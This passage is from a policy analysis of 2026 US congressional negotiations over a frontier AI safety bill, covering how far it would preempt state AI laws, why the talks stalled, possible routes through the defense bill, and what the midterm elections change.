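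- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- The bill would override state AI laws.

A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

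The senators published no text, and later reports have not made clear how much state law they meant to override. The override might be narrow, since the bill would cover only the most capable models and Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. But a clause limited to a few companies can still override state laws on many subjects. Cruz also led the effort to pass the 2025 moratorium, so he may not have settled for a narrower override.

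This bill would give safety advocates stronger federal duties than the FRONTIER Act, but even one-to-one preemption could displace more state frontier law under it. The FRONTIER Act leaves room to argue that New York could still ban the release of a dangerous model. If Congress imposed a duty of care and gave the government a power to block releases, a one-to-one clause would probably displace New York's ban too. It might also displace state laws that make developers liable for catastrophes, unless Congress expressly preserved them.

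Within a day of the optimistic report, Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Senator Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had raised concerns on X about the talks. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

The reported disputes concerned testing, disclosure and the government's powers, not the breadth of the override. The senators may have already agreed on its scope or left that argument until last. Either way, narrowing the override would not have resolved the disagreements holding up the bill. By September 29, the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the period between an election and the start of the new Congress.

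### Attempts at the end of the year

A lame-duck session gives Republican leaders a last chance to pass preemption while they control both chambers. They would still need 60 Senate votes for an ordinary bill, and Democrats who expect to set the agenda in January have little reason to make concessions in December. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune do not appear to have published a bill since the election.

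Another route is the annual defense bill. When House Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up on adding preemption to it in December 2025, he told reporters that "we're still looking at other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Republican leaders do not appear to have repeated the attempt in late 2026. The House passed its version of the next defense bill in July, 216 to 212. The AI measures that Lau and colleagues describe cover matters such as human command over autonomous weapons, AI incidents inside the Pentagon and Chinese AI capabilities, and none would override state law. LawAI likewise describes provisions on autonomous weapons and on how the military buys AI. House and Senate negotiators can add new material to the final version, so the lack of a preemption clause in July did not rule one out.

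The FRONTIER Act, like any other pending bill, will expire if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but they would have to start over in committee and could change the preemption clause. Trahan's November plan would let more protective state laws survive, which suggests that she would change the clause.

### What the midterms change

In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard. A frontier-only law could allow both by setting one national rule for the most advanced models and leaving other state AI laws in place.

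The election makes broad preemption much less likely. From January, Democrats will control the budget procedure that supporters of the 2025 moratorium used to avoid needing 60 votes. They will also choose the committee chairs, and Cantwell, who helped defeat the moratorium, is in line to lead the Commerce Committee. Supporters of a national standard will have to negotiate with Democrats.

That improves the prospects of a narrow clause relative to a broad one. Some Democrats would accept preemption on certain terms. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told Raw Story that "preemption makes sense" in the long term, but only if Congress meets certain conditions (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*). A frontier developer that fears a stricter California law in 2027 may decide that a narrow clause is the best it can get. Opponents of preemption would find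 it harder to organize a bloc vote if the only clause on offer spared child-safety, labor and discrimination laws.

But Democrats also have less reason to accept any ceiling. They will no longer need to make concessions to stop Republicans from passing something worse, and states can keep legislating in the meantime. Some may prefer to wait for a president who would sign a federal floor. Republicans will keep enough seats to block most bills in the Senate, and those who want broad preemption could use that power against a bill with only a narrow preemption clause.

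A presidential veto is the largest obstacle, because overriding one takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto creates an opening for light regulation. If so, Trump might agree to sign a narrow bill in return for weaker duties on developers instead of broader preemption. Congress could copy SB 53's disclosure rules and add little else. Companies would then get protection from stricter state frontier laws in exchange for duties that many of them already have.

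Democrats could make a veto harder by attaching a frontier bill to the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, which protects websites from liability. Congress overrode him within days. But large majorities of both parties already supported the 2020 bill, and adding an AI law that many Republicans opposed could leave a future defense bill without the votes for another override.

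Another serious incident could persuade Trump and more Republicans to support a frontier law without broader preemption. But the break-in at Hugging Face has not yet led Congress to pass binding rules for frontier developers.
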